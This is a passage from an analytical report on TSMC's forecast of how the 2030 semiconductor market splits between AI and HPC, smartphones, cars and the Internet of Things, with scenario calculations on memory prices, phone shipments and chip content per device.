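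The memory makers' results fit this too. In October Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), though that figure also includes phones and other products. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of an unnamed memory company's 86% gross margin, which means that manufacturing costs took 14 cents of each dollar of sales. If output had grown by 25%, WSTS's figures would imply that prices had risen about 3.6-fold. Before such a rise, the same costs would have taken about 50 cents of each dollar, leaving a margin that a memory maker might earn in a good year. Higher prices on roughly unchanged costs are therefore enough to explain the 86%.

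Nenni was right, and more so by December than when he wrote, but his point applies much less to accelerators. WSTS expects sales of logic chips, which include accelerators, to grow by 55%, or $165 billion, in 2026. That is 16% of the market's growth. TSMC's HPC revenue in the third quarter was 68% higher than a year earlier. Wei said in July that TSMC doesn't suddenly raise its prices by four or five times, because its customers wouldn't survive it. Some of the revenue increase comes from customers moving to newer, more expensive process nodes, but most of it probably comes from additional wafers.

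### What dearer memory does to the segment's share

Higher memory prices raise AI and high-performance computing's share of chip demand only if that segment buys a larger share of the world's memory than of the world's chips overall.

Take the 2025 market of $796 billion and suppose that AI and HPC had $400 billion of it, or 50%, which is within the range estimated for that year. Now let memory prices triple while everyone buys exactly the same chips as before. Memory sales rise by $460 billion and the market grows to $1,256 billion. What happens to the segment depends on how much of the memory it was buying:

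| Segment's part of memory purchases | Its sales after the price rise | Its share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $630 billion | 50% |
| 60% | $676 billion | 54% |
| 70% | $722 billion | 57% |

At 70%, the segment passes TSMC's forecast for 2030 without anyone buying an additional server. At 50% its share doesn't move.

Past sales suggest that computing buys more than its share of memory. When memory prices dropped in 2019, chip sales fell much further for computers than for communications. Computers' share jumped when memory recovered in 2024, though the start of heavy AI spending also contributed. Memory prices rose far more in 2026 than the tripling in the example, so it is quite possible that they alone raised computing's share by several percentage points that year. Phones need memory too, and higher memory prices raise the value of the chips in each phone but make the phone harder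 to sell.

If memory prices are raising the segment's share, they are probably doing so largely through its ordinary servers, storage systems and PCs rather than its AI racks. The AI boom would then be increasing the share of AI and HPC partly by making the segment's non-AI hardware more expensive. Memory and storage make up 41% of the chip content in Bernstein's rack, even at the high HBM price Bernstein expected for 2027, whereas WSTS forecasts that memory will make up 57% of the whole chip market in 2026 and 59% in 2027. The rack's percentage is lower because Nvidia's $55,000 GPUs account for so much of its chip value, and the segment's ordinary hardware has no chips that expensive.

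Buyers are starting to respond. Microsoft's revenue from devices and from Windows licences for new PCs fell by 22% in the third quarter, and chief executive Satya Nadella blamed weak demand on high prices caused by the memory shortage, according to ServerNews. Nvidia may also be sharply cutting the amount of memory in its Vera Rubin rack, which could reduce the related costs by almost half, according to an analysis by the brokerage GF Securities cited in TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026).

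## Why the smartphone share is falling

Smartphones' share of the chip market has dropped from around 20% to around 14% because the rest of the market has grown faster. By rough estimates, smartphone chip sales rose by more than half in a year, to about $250 billion. Phone makers will ship about 14% fewer smartphones in 2026 than in 2025, but the chips in each one are worth far more, mostly because memory costs about four times as much.

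Smartphone chip sales equal the number of phones shipped multiplied by the average value of the chips in each phone. For most of the past decade, only the value per phone has grown.

### Phones shipped

Smartphone shipments last fell short of a billion a year in 2012, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), which covers the December forecast of the research firm IDC. They peaked at a little under 1.5 billion in 2016 and were down to 1.26 billion in 2025, by the count in IDC (2026). By the time of the peak, most people who could afford a smartphone owned one, so most sales were replacements. The number of replacements depends on how long people keep their phones:

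> yearly shipments ≈ phones in use ÷ years an owner keeps a phone

If owners kept their phones about six months longer, that could explain nearly all of the 2026 drop in shipments, even if no one gave up their phone. For example, if 4.4 billion phones are in use and owners replace them every three and a half years, makers ship about 1.26 billion a year. If owners wait four years instead, shipments fall to 1.10 billion. The two starting numbers are illustrative.

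Before 2026, the worst yearly fall in smartphone shipments was 11.3%, in 2022, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Global Smartphone Shipments Are Heading for a Record Drop in 2026* (Leon, 2026). Shipments then grew for ten quarters in a row until memory prices ended the recovery, according to *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026).

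| Year | IDC | Counterpoint Research |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.27 billion | 1.26 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.09 billion | 1.08 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | 0.95 billion | 1.02 billion |
| 2028 (forecast) | 0.98 billion | 1.08 billion |

Neither firm expects shipments to return to their 2025 level by 2030. *Спрос ИИ на память обвалил мировой прогноз поставок смартфонов* (72news, 2026) reports IDC's view.

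These forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025 IDC expected shipments to fall only 0.9% in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Component shortage, product delays to dent smartphone industry growth in 2026* (2025). It revised the fall to 13.9% in May 2026, 16.7% in August and 14% in December. The 2026 figure is now fairly certain, because makers shipped about 821 million phones in the first three quarters and need about 269 million in the fourth to reach 1.09 billion. That would be 20% fewer than a year earlier, a slightly smaller fall than the third quarter's 22%, which was the largest on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 2027 figure is much less certain, since IDC recently changed it from a 2.9% fall to a 12.6% fall.

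### The chips in an expensive phone and a cheap one

Analysts estimate chip content by taking a phone apart and pricing each component. The total is the phone's bill of materials, which also covers parts that aren't chips, such as the screen, battery and case.

| Part | iPhone 17 Pro Max, 2025 | Cheap Android phone, early 2026, per $100 of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | $75–90 | about $15, including the modem |
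| Working memory and flash storage | about $42 | $43 |
| Modem | $30–90 | in the processor |
| Camera sensors | $25–45 | about $3 |
| These chips together | about $170–270 | about $60 |

The sources for the expensive phone's figures don't agree well. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max Teardown* puts the processor at about 15% of the cost and the cameras at more than 27%. Counterpoint's estimates, as reported in MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Max Component Costs Could Rise Nearly $300* (2026), imply a total of roughly $500 for the version with the most storage they compared. Applying TechInsights' percentages to that total gives $75 for the processor and $135 for the cameras. TelecomTalk's *iPhone 17 Pro Max Build Cost Breakdown* lists $90 for the processor, $80 for the cameras and $90 for the modem. It describes the modem as Apple's own, but TechInsights found a Qualcomm one, so the $90 modem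 figure is somewhat doubtful, and the lower figure of $30 is a guess. Only the sensor in a camera is a chip, and the table is based on the assumption that it makes up a third of the camera's cost.

For the cheap phone, only the memory figure has a source, and the other entries are guesses. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) puts memory at 43% of the parts cost of a phone that sells for less than $200 wholesale. Both columns leave out the smaller radio and power-management chips.

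A cheaper phone can still have an expensive processor. The processor makes up 18.5% of the cost of the iPhone 17e, Apple's entry-level model, a larger share than in the Pro Max, according to TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 17e Teardown Reveals A19 Processor, SK hynix Memory*.

The average value of the chips in a phone can also be estimated from total sales. The WSTS data suggest that smartphone chip sales were $120–210 billion in 2025, or $95–167 per phone. Sales of $160 billion, near the middle of that range, give $127 per phone. That may be a little high, because phones under $200 made up 42% of shipments that year and probably had only about $40 of chips each at 2025 prices.

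### What dearer memory did to phones

C.C. Wei's July warning about component prices covered the whole "price-sensitive end-market segment", and he said TSMC was planning cautiously as a result, according to LSEG's transcript. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) estimates that by then the cost of parts had risen 70% in a year for cheap phones, 52% for mid-range phones and nearly 50% for premium ones. Memory accounted for nearly all of the increase in cheap phones, and in premium phones working memory had overtaken the processor as the most expensive component.

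Phone makers can pass the cost on to buyers. IDC expects the average phone to sell for $586 in 2026, up 28.7%, and assumes that every major brand will raise prices by 10–30%. By IDC's figures, buyers will spend about 11% more in total on 14% fewer phones. Even Apple may not recover the whole increase. According to Bai's *iPhone 17 Pro Max and iPhone 18 Pro Max BoM Cost Comparison*, parts for the one-terabyte iPhone 18 Pro Max cost nearly $300 more than those for its predecessor, and a $200 price rise would leave Apple with a slightly lower margin.

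ETV Bharat's *Smartphones Sales To Fall Again In 2027* (2026) reports that some makers have cut the amount of memory in their phones or dropped models that lose money. Makers of cheap phones have little else to cut. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) reports that memory makes up over 65% of the parts cost at the low end and that shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter.

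Xiaomi, for example, shipped 29.1% fewer phones in the third quarter than a year earlier, but its average price was 39.8% higher, according to 72news. Together, these figures imply that its phone revenue was almost unchanged (0.709 × 1.398 = 0.99).

IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall by 353 million, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Total phone shipments would fall by only 314 million, so shipments above $200 would rise slightly. Some of the phones above $200 are last year's cheap models at a higher price. People who can't pay more are no longer buying new smartphones. Shipments in Africa fell 39% in the third quarter, and Omdia (2026) reports that buyers in some poorer countries have gone back to basic feature phones.

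Higher memory prices also raise the chip value of each phone sold, by an amount that depends on how much memory phones had to begin with. At TelecomTalk's prices, the average 2025 phone had perhaps $35 of memory and storage, which leaves $92 for other chips if the total was $127. IDC put memory costs up nearly 300% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 350% in the third, so four times the 2025 price is a fair average for the year.

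> 2025: ($92 + $35) × 1.26 billion phones ≈ $160 billion
> 2026: ($92 + $140) × 1.09 billion phones ≈ $253 billion

By this estimate, higher memory prices added several times as much to the total as the fall in the number of phones removed. $253 billion is 14% of the $1,803 billion that WSTS forecasts for the 2026 market. Starting from the lowest and highest estimates for 2025 gives 12% and 16%, and in both cases the share has fallen since 2025.

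The calculation keeps the other chips at $92 a phone, which is probably too low. According to Particle.news' *2026 Smartphone SoC Shipments Seen Down 7%*, Counterpoint expected revenue from phone processors to grow by a double-digit percentage in 2026, even as the number sold fell 7%, because sales were shifting to more expensive phones. Still, WSTS expects worldwide sales of chips other than memory to grow 38% in 2026. To keep pace, the value of these chips in each phone would have to rise about 60%, and nothing in the cost estimates suggests an increase that large.

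### What it would take to reach $300 billion

Dividing TSMC's $300 billion by the number of phones shipped gives the chip content each would need:

| Phones shipped in 2030 | Chip content needed per phone |
|---|---|
| 0.95 billion (IDC's forecast for 2027) | $316 |
| 1.04 billion | $288 |
| 1.15 billion | $261 |
| 1.26 billion (the 2025 level) | $238 |
| 1.47 billion (roughly the 2016 peak) | $204 |

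The last two rows look out of reach if IDC and Counterpoint are right. Growth of 3–6% a year from their 2028 forecasts would give 1.04 to 1.21 billion phones in 2030. At 1.15 billion, the average phone would need about twice the chip content it had in 2025, but only about 12% more than the $232 estimated for 2026.

So the $300 billion depends mainly on the price of memory in 2030. Suppose the value of the other chips in a phone grows 5% a year from 2025, as processors improve and the cheapest models disappear, and the amount of memory per phone grows 10% a year. For comparison, average working memory rose from 7.4 to 8.4 gigabytes, or about 14%, in the year to December 2025, according to MacTech's *Apple's average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026).

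| Price of phone memory in 2030 | Chip content per phone | Sales at 1.15 billion phones |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2025 | $174 | $200 billion |
| Twice as high | $230 | $265 billion |
| Three times as high | $287 | $330 billion |
| Four times as high | $343 | $394 billion |

On these assumptions, phone chips reach $300 billion if memory costs about 2.5 times what it did in 2025. The multiple is 3.3 with the lowest estimate of chip content in 2025 and 1.6 with the highest. The forecast is plausible because it would still hold if memory prices fell considerably from their 2026 level. If they fell back to their 2025 level, phone chips would probably come to about two thirds of TSMC's figure.

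IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and thinks memory makers will give their new capacity to AI and servers first because those customers bring higher margins. That makes $300 billion of phone chip sales more likely, but spending on chips is limited by what phone buyers will pay. Chips took about 28% of the money spent on phones in 2025, by the estimates above, and about 40% in 2026. At IDC's forecast of $650 billion in phone sales for 2027, $300 billion of chips would be 46%. Phone makers also have to pay for screens, cameras, assembly and marketing out of the rest, so total spending on phones would probably have to keep growing for chip sales to reach $300 billion.

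### Phones on new process nodes

Zhang pointed out that phones are still among the first products made on a new process node. TSMC's 2-nanometre node brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to LSEG's transcript. TSMC's inventory grew by seven days, mainly because of increased 2-nanometre production. That timing fits the autumn phone launches, though other customers use the node too. Counterpoint expected the iPhone 18 Pro Max, which Apple introduced in September, to have a 2-nanometre processor.

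Phone processors are good first products for a new manufacturing process because they are small. Every new process leaves defects scattered across the wafer, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the fraction of working chips is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 82% of one-square-centimetre phone processors work, compared with about 20% of eight-square-centimetre accelerator chips. Designers can switch off damaged parts of a large chip and sell the rest, so the real gap is narrower.

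Phones also create demand for many chips at once. A wafer holds roughly 620 processors of that size, about 510 of them usable, so a hundred million phones need about 200,000 wafers. Apple has spread this demand out a little in 2026 by delaying the standard iPhone 18 until 2027, Omdia reports.

AI accelerators bring in far more money than phone processors for a similar amount of silicon. The four largest cloud companies could buy at most about 3.9 million Rubin GPUs with their 2026 budgets. If each GPU has two dies of the largest printable size, making them would take about 130,000 wafers before allowing for defects. At $55,000 per GPU, they would sell for $215 billion. A hundred million phone processors at $90 each would sell for $9 billion. Phone processors can therefore fill a new factory while adding very little to the growth of chip sales. TSMC's smartphone revenue was about flat over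 the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the 2-nanometre node was ramping up.

So far, AI chips have mostly moved to new nodes after phones. Apple put 3-nanometre processors in phones in 2023, and Nvidia's first 3-nanometre data-centre GPUs, the Rubin generation, came about three years later. This order may change. Wei said in July that both smartphone and AI customers had shown strong interest in A14, the full node after 2 nanometres, which is due to enter volume production in 2028. AI chips are most likely to lead at A16. TSMC developed this relative of the 2-nanometre node mainly for HPC chips, and it supplies power through the back of the chip, which helps most in large processors that draw a lot of current. TSMC plans to bring the same feature to the A14 family in 2029 with a version called A12, and an AI chip could well be the first to use that too.

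### AI that runs on the phone

Running AI on the phone avoids the delay of sending each request to a data centre. TSMC's Ray Wan named low delay and low power use among the main requirements for such devices, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC symposium spotlights AI expansion, advanced packaging demand* (2026). On-device AI could raise a phone's chip content through a more powerful processor and more memory.

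An AI model running on a phone has to be held in working memory. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 3.5 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. That is over 40% of the memory in the average phone at the end of 2025, and the operating system and apps need memory too. Adding 4 gigabytes to a phone would cost about $7 at the 2025 price given by TelecomTalk and $29 at four times that price. If makers added it to all 1.15 billion phones in 2030, chip sales would rise by $8 billion at the lower price and $33 billion at the higher one.

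The larger sum is 11% of TSMC's $300 billion, so on-device AI could significantly change the smartphone forecast. But that sum is largest when memory is expensive, which is when phone makers are least willing to add more. Counterpoint expects on-device AI to support better specifications and higher prices but not a broad surge in shipments, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计 2027 年全球智能手机出货再降 6%，2028 年迎来首次反弹* (2026). Phone makers can also avoid the extra memory by running the AI in a data centre, which moves the chip sales to AI and HPC.

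## Cars and the Internet of Things

In 2026, automotive's share of TSMC's 2030 forecast fell from 15% to 10% because the forecast total rose by half while the value for cars stayed at about $150 billion. Zhang linked the larger total to higher memory prices, which add less to the value of chips for cars than for servers or phones. Cars mostly use older types of memory, and S&P Global (2026) estimated that prices for these rose about 70% over the year to early 2026, far less than the increase phone makers faced.

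TSMC doesn't seem to have given a reason for the lower share, and neither Nenni nor Silicon Semiconductor reports one from the 2026 symposiums. Zhang said in May 2025 that the car market had weakened, according to Taiwan News, but he gave the 15% figure in the same talk, so a weak car market was not enough by itself to make TSMC lower the share.

Reaching $150 billion has become harder since TSMC first forecast it. The WSTS shares imply that car chip sales fell from about $90 billion in 2023 to $80 billion in 2024. To reach the forecast, sales would have had to grow 7.6% a year from the 2023 level, but they now need to grow 11–15% a year from 2025.

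### Cars built and chips per car

As with phones, chip sales depend on the number of vehicles built and the value of the chips in each. The number of vehicles changes little. S&P Global's *E/E & Semiconductor Service dataset* (2025) puts growth in light-vehicle production at 3% in 2025 and forecasts a 0.5% decline in 2026. Nearly all the growth in chip sales must therefore come from a higher chip value per vehicle. The calculations below assume 90 million vehicles a year, a round number close to recent output.

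Electric cars contain more chips mainly because of how they handle power. The battery supplies direct current, but the motor usually runs on alternating current, so power chips switch the current on and off thousands of times a second to convert it. Other chips control charging and monitor the battery cells. Infineon (2021), a German chipmaker, put the average value of the chips in full hybrids, plug-in hybrids and battery cars at $834 in 2020, including $330 for the electric drive's power chips. Mild hybrids, which have only a small electric motor to help the engine, averaged $572. The chips for the body, safety systems and infotainment cost $396 in both groups.

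By 2024 the average battery-electric car contained about $1,300 worth of chips, according to Quartr's *Infineon Technologies (IFX) Status Update summary* (2026). S&P Global estimates that electric cars have 2 to 2.5 times the chip value of petrol cars, which implies $520–650 for a petrol car.

TSMC's forecast works out at

> $150 billion ÷ 90 million vehicles ≈ $1,670 per vehicle.

Infineon expects the average battery car to contain $1,650 worth of chips in 2030. TSMC's figure would require about the same average across all cars, including petrol ones. The average for all cars in 2025 was roughly $830 to $1,000.

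Car-chip analysts expect less than TSMC does. Their forecasts run to 2031, so the 2030 figures below are calculated from their growth rates.

| Forecast | 2025 sales | 2030 sales | Chips per vehicle in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | not given | $150 billion | $1,670 |
| Yole Group, higher forecast | $77 billion | $142 billion | $1,570 |
| S&P Global | $90 billion | $129 billion | $1,440 |
| Yole Group, lower forecast | $74 billion | $106 billion | $1,180 |

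Both Yole forecasts appear in Yole Group's *Automotive Semiconductor Trends 2026* (2026). The higher one matches the report's headline, so the lower one may be left over from an earlier version. The figures for 2025 also differ. Evertiq's *Dominacja Infineon na rynku półprzewodników dla motoryzacji* (2026) cites $74.4 billion from the research firm TechInsights, which is near the bottom of the range.

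TSMC's 10% is a rounded share that could represent anything from about $113 billion to $188 billion. S&P Global's forecast and Yole's higher one both fall within that range, so the lower share does not suggest that TSMC is unusually pessimistic about cars.

Infineon's figures for individual cars point to a similar total. Infineon expects electrified cars to rise from 20% of the market in 2024 to 45% in 2030. If electrified cars contain an average of $1,650 of chips in 2030, and the ratio of chip value between petrol and electrified cars stays the same, the average for all cars is about $1,110–1,200 and total chip sales are $100–108 billion. But the same method gives only $61–70 billion for 2024, when the WSTS figure was $80 billion, so it probably undercounts sales. Raising the 2030 result by the percentage needed to match the WSTS figure in 2024 gives $123–131 billion, close to S&P Global's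 forecast.

The number of electric cars has a fairly small effect on this total. If their share in 2030 were ten percentage points lower, nine million cars would each have $825–990 less in chips, which would cut sales by $7–9 billion, or about 5–6% of TSMC's figure. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecasts that battery cars' lead in chip content will peak around 2029.

Chip content is rising in petrol cars too, because driver assistance and large screens need processors and memory in any type of car. S&P Global expects chip sales for the more advanced driver-assistance systems to double between 2026 and 2031, and demand for car memory to grow by nearly 20% a year. Some of that growth comes from higher prices. Yole expects carmakers to respond by offering the new features in expensive models first, or by charging drivers to activate them, so more expensive memory could slow the spread of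 the systems that use it.

### Excess stock and the recovery

Chipmakers' sales to the car industry can fall while carmakers build more cars. After the chip shortage of 2021, many customers held more stock than they needed and then ran it down. Suppose a parts maker uses 100 chips a month and keeps six months' supply. If over the next year it cuts its stock to four months' supply, it buys 1,000 chips instead of 1,200, a drop of 17%. The year after, it goes back to buying 1,200, and the chipmaker's sales rise 20% although the number of chips going into cars hasn't changed.

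Something like this happened between 2023 and 2026. TSMC describes a severe and widespread inventory correction in 2023, and its automotive, industrial and Internet of Things markets were still weak in 2024. The two main counts differ on car chips in 2024. S&P Global calls the market stagnant, while the WSTS shares imply that it fell by about 11%.

Infineon is the largest supplier of car chips, with 12.8% of the market in 2025 by TechInsights' count. Its revenue fell 4% in the six months to March 2025, mainly because of lower prices and customers' stock reductions, especially for classic automotive applications, according to Infineon's *Quarterly Report* (2025). Over the full financial year, which ended in September, its automotive revenue fell 4.1% to €7.4 billion, according to Europa Press' *Infineon cierra su año fiscal con unas ganancias de 1.015 millones* (2025).

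That November, Infineon's chief executive, Jochen Hanebeck, said many car customers were ordering at short notice, and he feared they would cut their stocks to unsustainable levels by year-end. Volksstimme's *Infineon setzt auf KI-Boom nach Gewinneinbruch 2025* (2025) reports that Infineon was holding about 30 days more stock than it wanted, which tied up around €1 billion.

Electric cars were also selling more slowly than the industry had planned. In the United States, the end of government incentives hurt sales of battery cars, and in Europe carmakers got more time to meet carbon dioxide limits, according to S&P Global's *2026 Automotive Analyst Outlook*. Hsiao reports in *Infineon flags China EV headwinds as pricing pressure drags on auto outlook* that Hanebeck also pointed to difficulties in China's electric-car market and to price competition in power modules. Sales were still growing,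 but a forecast reported by TVBS News had growth in electric vehicles slowing from 21.8% in 2025 to 15.2% in 2026. Yole assumes in its 2026 forecast that electrification will speed up again.

The recovery shows in the results of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker that gets more than half its revenue from cars. Its total revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was still 2% lower than a year earlier, although NXP (2025) saw signs of a cyclical recovery. For the second quarter of 2026, NXP (2026) reported automotive revenue of $1.94 billion, up 12%.

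| NXP revenue | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive | $1,729 million | $1,938 million | 12% |
| Industrial and Internet of Things | $546 million | $755 million | 38% |
| Everything else | $651 million | $803 million | 23% |
| Total | $2,926 million | $3,496 million | 19% |

Automotive's share of NXP's revenue fell from 59% to 55% even as its sales recovered, because the company's other markets grew faster.

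Infineon's recovery came a little later. Infineon (2026) reported record revenue of €4.7 billion for the quarter to September 2026, with a significant rise in automotive sales, and expects automotive revenue to grow by a mid-teens percentage in the following financial year. This is roughly the rate the market needs to reach $150 billion, but the market would have to sustain it for five years, and growth gets a lift only once when customers stop running down their stocks. Car production won't help much in the short run either, since TSMC expects it to be flat or slightly lower in 2026 as subsidies fade.

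### The Internet of Things at a constant 10%

The Internet of Things kept its 10% share in TSMC's 2026 forecast, so its implied value rose from $100 billion to $150 billion. TSMC doesn't appear to have explained this increase either, and may not have intended one. An unchanged estimate of $120 billion, for example, would have been 12% of the old total and 8% of the new one, which both become 10% when rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

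TSMC's Internet of Things segment includes smartwatches, factory automation, shop systems and equipment for smart cities. These connected products mostly do modest amounts of computing, often on a small battery. Their chips are much cheaper than a server's, so the segment depends on large numbers of devices. TSMC estimates that shipments grew 11% in 2025 after a sluggish 2024, and it expects high single-digit growth in 2026.

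Growth in shipments alone probably won't bring the segment to $150 billion. If shipments rose 10% a year and each device kept the same value of chips, sales in 2025 would have to have been about $93 billion:

$150 billion ÷ 1.10⁵ ≈ $93 billion.

That looks too high. All consumer, industrial and government chips came to about $119–135 billion in 2025, including chips for televisions, games consoles and military equipment. If, for illustration, the Internet of Things accounted for $60 billion of this, the chips in the average device would have to be worth about 55% more by 2030.

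AI features could raise the value per device, as they could for phones. TSMC (2025) argued that everyday electronics and appliances would do heavier computing as they gained AI functions, but would still have little battery power to spare. It was already making chips for them with a low-power version of its 6-nanometre process, and was developing a 4-nanometre successor. NXP's 38% growth in industrial and connected devices is consistent with a strong market, but part of it is a rebound from the years of excess stock.

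### The case for self-driving cars and robots

TSMC uses the term "physical AI" for AI that controls machines in the real world, mainly self-driving cars and robots. A self-driving car has to combine data from its cameras and other sensors, work out what is around it and choose an action, such as braking, within a fraction of a second. That leaves no time to rely on a distant data centre, so the computer must be in the car, and it must keep working through heat, cold and vibration for years. TSMC argues that humanoid robots will have similar needs, and will also need chips to control their joints and manage their power.

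Zhang said in 2025 that most self-driving functions ran on 12- and 8-nanometre chips but could move to 5 nanometres. In 2026, TSMC started production of its 3-nanometre process for cars, and customers plan to use it in more than ten products. Customers began designing for it in 2023, which shows how slowly new chips reach cars. The 2-nanometre version is due to qualify in 2028, which leaves little time for it to affect sales in 2030, even though TSMC lets customers start their designs early.

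Most car chips will stay on older processes. Yole expects processes finer than 28 nanometres to account for 15% of the wafers used for car chips in 2031, up from about 9% in 2025. Advanced chips will account for a larger share of spending than of wafers, because each advanced wafer costs more.

Self-driving could plausibly close the gap between S&P Global's forecast and TSMC's. The difference in 2030 is about $21 billion, or $230 for every vehicle built. An extra $2,300 of self-driving chips in one new car in ten would cover it. But Infineon estimates that high-end battery cars in 2030 will have $2,500 of chips in total, compared with $1,650 for the average battery car, so the extra $2,300 would require a much more expensive computer than Infineon seems to expect.

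Robots are less likely to matter by 2030, although C.C. Wei said in July 2025 that major customers expected the market for humanoid robots to be ten times that for electric cars, according to TVBS News' *TSMC chief* (2025). DVN (2026), a trade publication on driver-assistance technology, gives a guideline of about $500 of chips per humanoid robot, from an interview with Infineon. At that value, manufacturers would have to build 30 million robots a year to reach 1% of a $1.5 trillion chip market. Infineon doesn't make the large AI processors that such robots use, so the $500 may leave out the most expensive part. With $2,000 of chips in each robot, manufacturers would still have to build 7.5 million a year, and hardly anyone owns one now.

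TSMC's own reported projection for robots is also modest. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 10-Year Boom from Humanoids* (2025), citing Taiwanese newspapers, says TSMC expects 1.3 billion AI robots in use by 2030, in a market worth $35 billion. That is only $27 per robot, so either most of them are simple machines or the $35 billion covers a single year's sales. According to the article, the main effect on TSMC's business will come between 2030 and 2040.

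### Where robot chips would count

TSMC's annual report doesn't list robots under any platform. Its April 2026 announcement discussed humanoid robots under the heading "Automotive and Robotics". The previous year's announcement had a heading for cars alone and didn't mention robots. This suggests that TSMC may count humanoid robots with cars, but a press release heading is weak evidence of how its forecasters count sales. A factory robot arm more likely belongs to the Internet of Things, which includes manufacturing automation.

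Tesla's Optimus robot uses chips that the company designed for driver assistance, according to TrendForce. These chips count as automotive in a Tesla car, but in the robot they could count as either automotive or Internet of Things. The servers that train the robot's software would almost certainly count as AI and HPC, as they do for self-driving cars.

Whether TSMC counts robots under automotive makes little difference to the published shares for 2030. Even if the whole $35 billion robot market consisted of chips and TSMC added all of it to automotive, that segment would have about 12% of the chip market, which still rounds to 10%.

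## What would change the 2030 mix

AI and high-performance computing would lose their majority of the chip market if their 2030 sales were more than 18% below TSMC's forecast while the other segments met theirs. Smartphones would draw level if the shortfall reached 64%. As of December 2026, the forecast looks more likely to be too low than too high, because the market has probably already passed TSMC's 2030 total.

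### How far AI sales could miss

TSMC's figures leave $675 billion for everything other than AI and HPC. If that amount stays fixed and AI and HPC sales are *A* billion dollars, their share is

*A* ÷ (*A* + 675).

| AI and HPC sales in 2030 | Compared with TSMC's figure | Whole market | AI and HPC share | Smartphone share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300bn | −64% | $975bn | 31% | 31% |
| $500bn | −39% | $1,175bn | 43% | 26% |
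| $675bn | −18% | $1,350bn | 50% | 22% |
| $825bn | same | $1,500bn | 55% | 20% |
| $1,325bn | +61% | $2,000bn | 66% | 15% |
| $1,925bn | +133% | $2,600bn | 74% | 12% |

An 18% drop can happen in one bad year. Sales of chips for computers fell 18.7% in 2019, when memory prices dropped. But other chips also sold badly that year, with communications chips down 10.5%. If 2030 sales fell short of TSMC's figures by 18.7% for AI and HPC and 10.5% for everything else, AI and HPC would still have 53% of the market. Assuming that other segments' sales stay fixed therefore overstates how easily AI and HPC could lose their majority.

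The last two rows have the opposite problem, because they assign every dollar above TSMC's total to AI and HPC, although some of the extra money would come from more expensive memory in phones and cars. AI and HPC would make up 66% of a $2 trillion market if they supplied all of the extra $500 billion, and 55% if every segment grew in proportion.

### If memory prices return to their 2025 level

Memory is the part of the total most likely to shrink quickly. When TSMC presented its forecast in April, Gartner (2026) expected 2026 prices to rise 125% for DRAM and 234% for flash memory. A return to 2025 prices would then be a fall of 56% for DRAM and 70% for flash, or very roughly 60% overall.

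Suppose TSMC's $1.5 trillion includes $516 billion of memory, the difference between its symposium total and its annual report's figure for non-memory chips, and that TSMC assumed the memory prices Gartner expected. If prices were about 60% lower and buyers took the same amount of memory, the market would shrink by $310 billion to $1.19 trillion. The AI and HPC share would then depend on how much of the memory that segment was buying.

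| AI and HPC's part of memory purchases | AI and HPC sales | AI and HPC share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $639 billion | 54% |
| 70% | $608 billion | 51% |
| 80% | $577 billion | 48% |

In the second and third rows, the segment loses a quarter or more of its sales but only four to seven points of share, because the whole market shrinks. The assumption about purchases is also harsh. A cloud company with a fixed budget could spend its savings on memory on more accelerators, which would keep the money in the segment. Phone and PC makers would probably put more memory in each device, which would also help smartphones.

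A fall in memory prices around 2030 is quite plausible because of when new supply is due. Counterpoint Research expects most new flash capacity to start up in 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026). SEMI has raised its forecast for 2028 spending on the main wafer-processing equipment from $200 billion to $220 billion, partly because of memory, as 聯合新聞網's *AI改寫半導體成長曲線 SEMI上修預估值* (2026) reports. Memory makers have often built too much at the end of a shortage, and this time the extra factories would open just before 2030.

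The market could still reach TSMC's total even then. If memory volume grew 20% a year from 2025 and prices returned to their 2025 level, memory sales in 2030 would be about $570 billion. WSTS expects sales of all other chips to reach $1,064 billion in 2027. The 2030 market would be about $1.64 trillion if those sales stayed at that level, but only $1.35 trillion if they fell back to their 2026 level of $780 billion.

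### How much of the $1.5 trillion has already arrived

At the start of May, SIA president John Neuffer still expected 2026 chip sales of about $1 trillion (Evertiq, *Global semi sales grow 25% from 4Q25 to 1Q26*, 2026). The year's total passed $1 trillion in August (Evertiq, *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026*, 2026). Sales were $702 billion in the first half (EconoTimes, *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion*, 2026) and $517.7 billion in the third quarter (Chen, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, 2026).

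That makes about $1.22 trillion in nine months, or 81% of TSMC's total for 2030. At the third quarter's pace of $173 billion a month, the remaining $280 billion would take until about 20 November. Four quarters at that pace would bring in $2.07 trillion.

AI and HPC have probably passed their forecast share of the market too. Smartphones account for about 12–16% of 2026 sales, according to the estimates based on chip content. If car chip sales grow by 10–25% this year and sales for the Internet of Things and everything else grow by 20–100%, those segments make up another 12–21%. That leaves 63–76% of the market, or $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, for AI and HPC.

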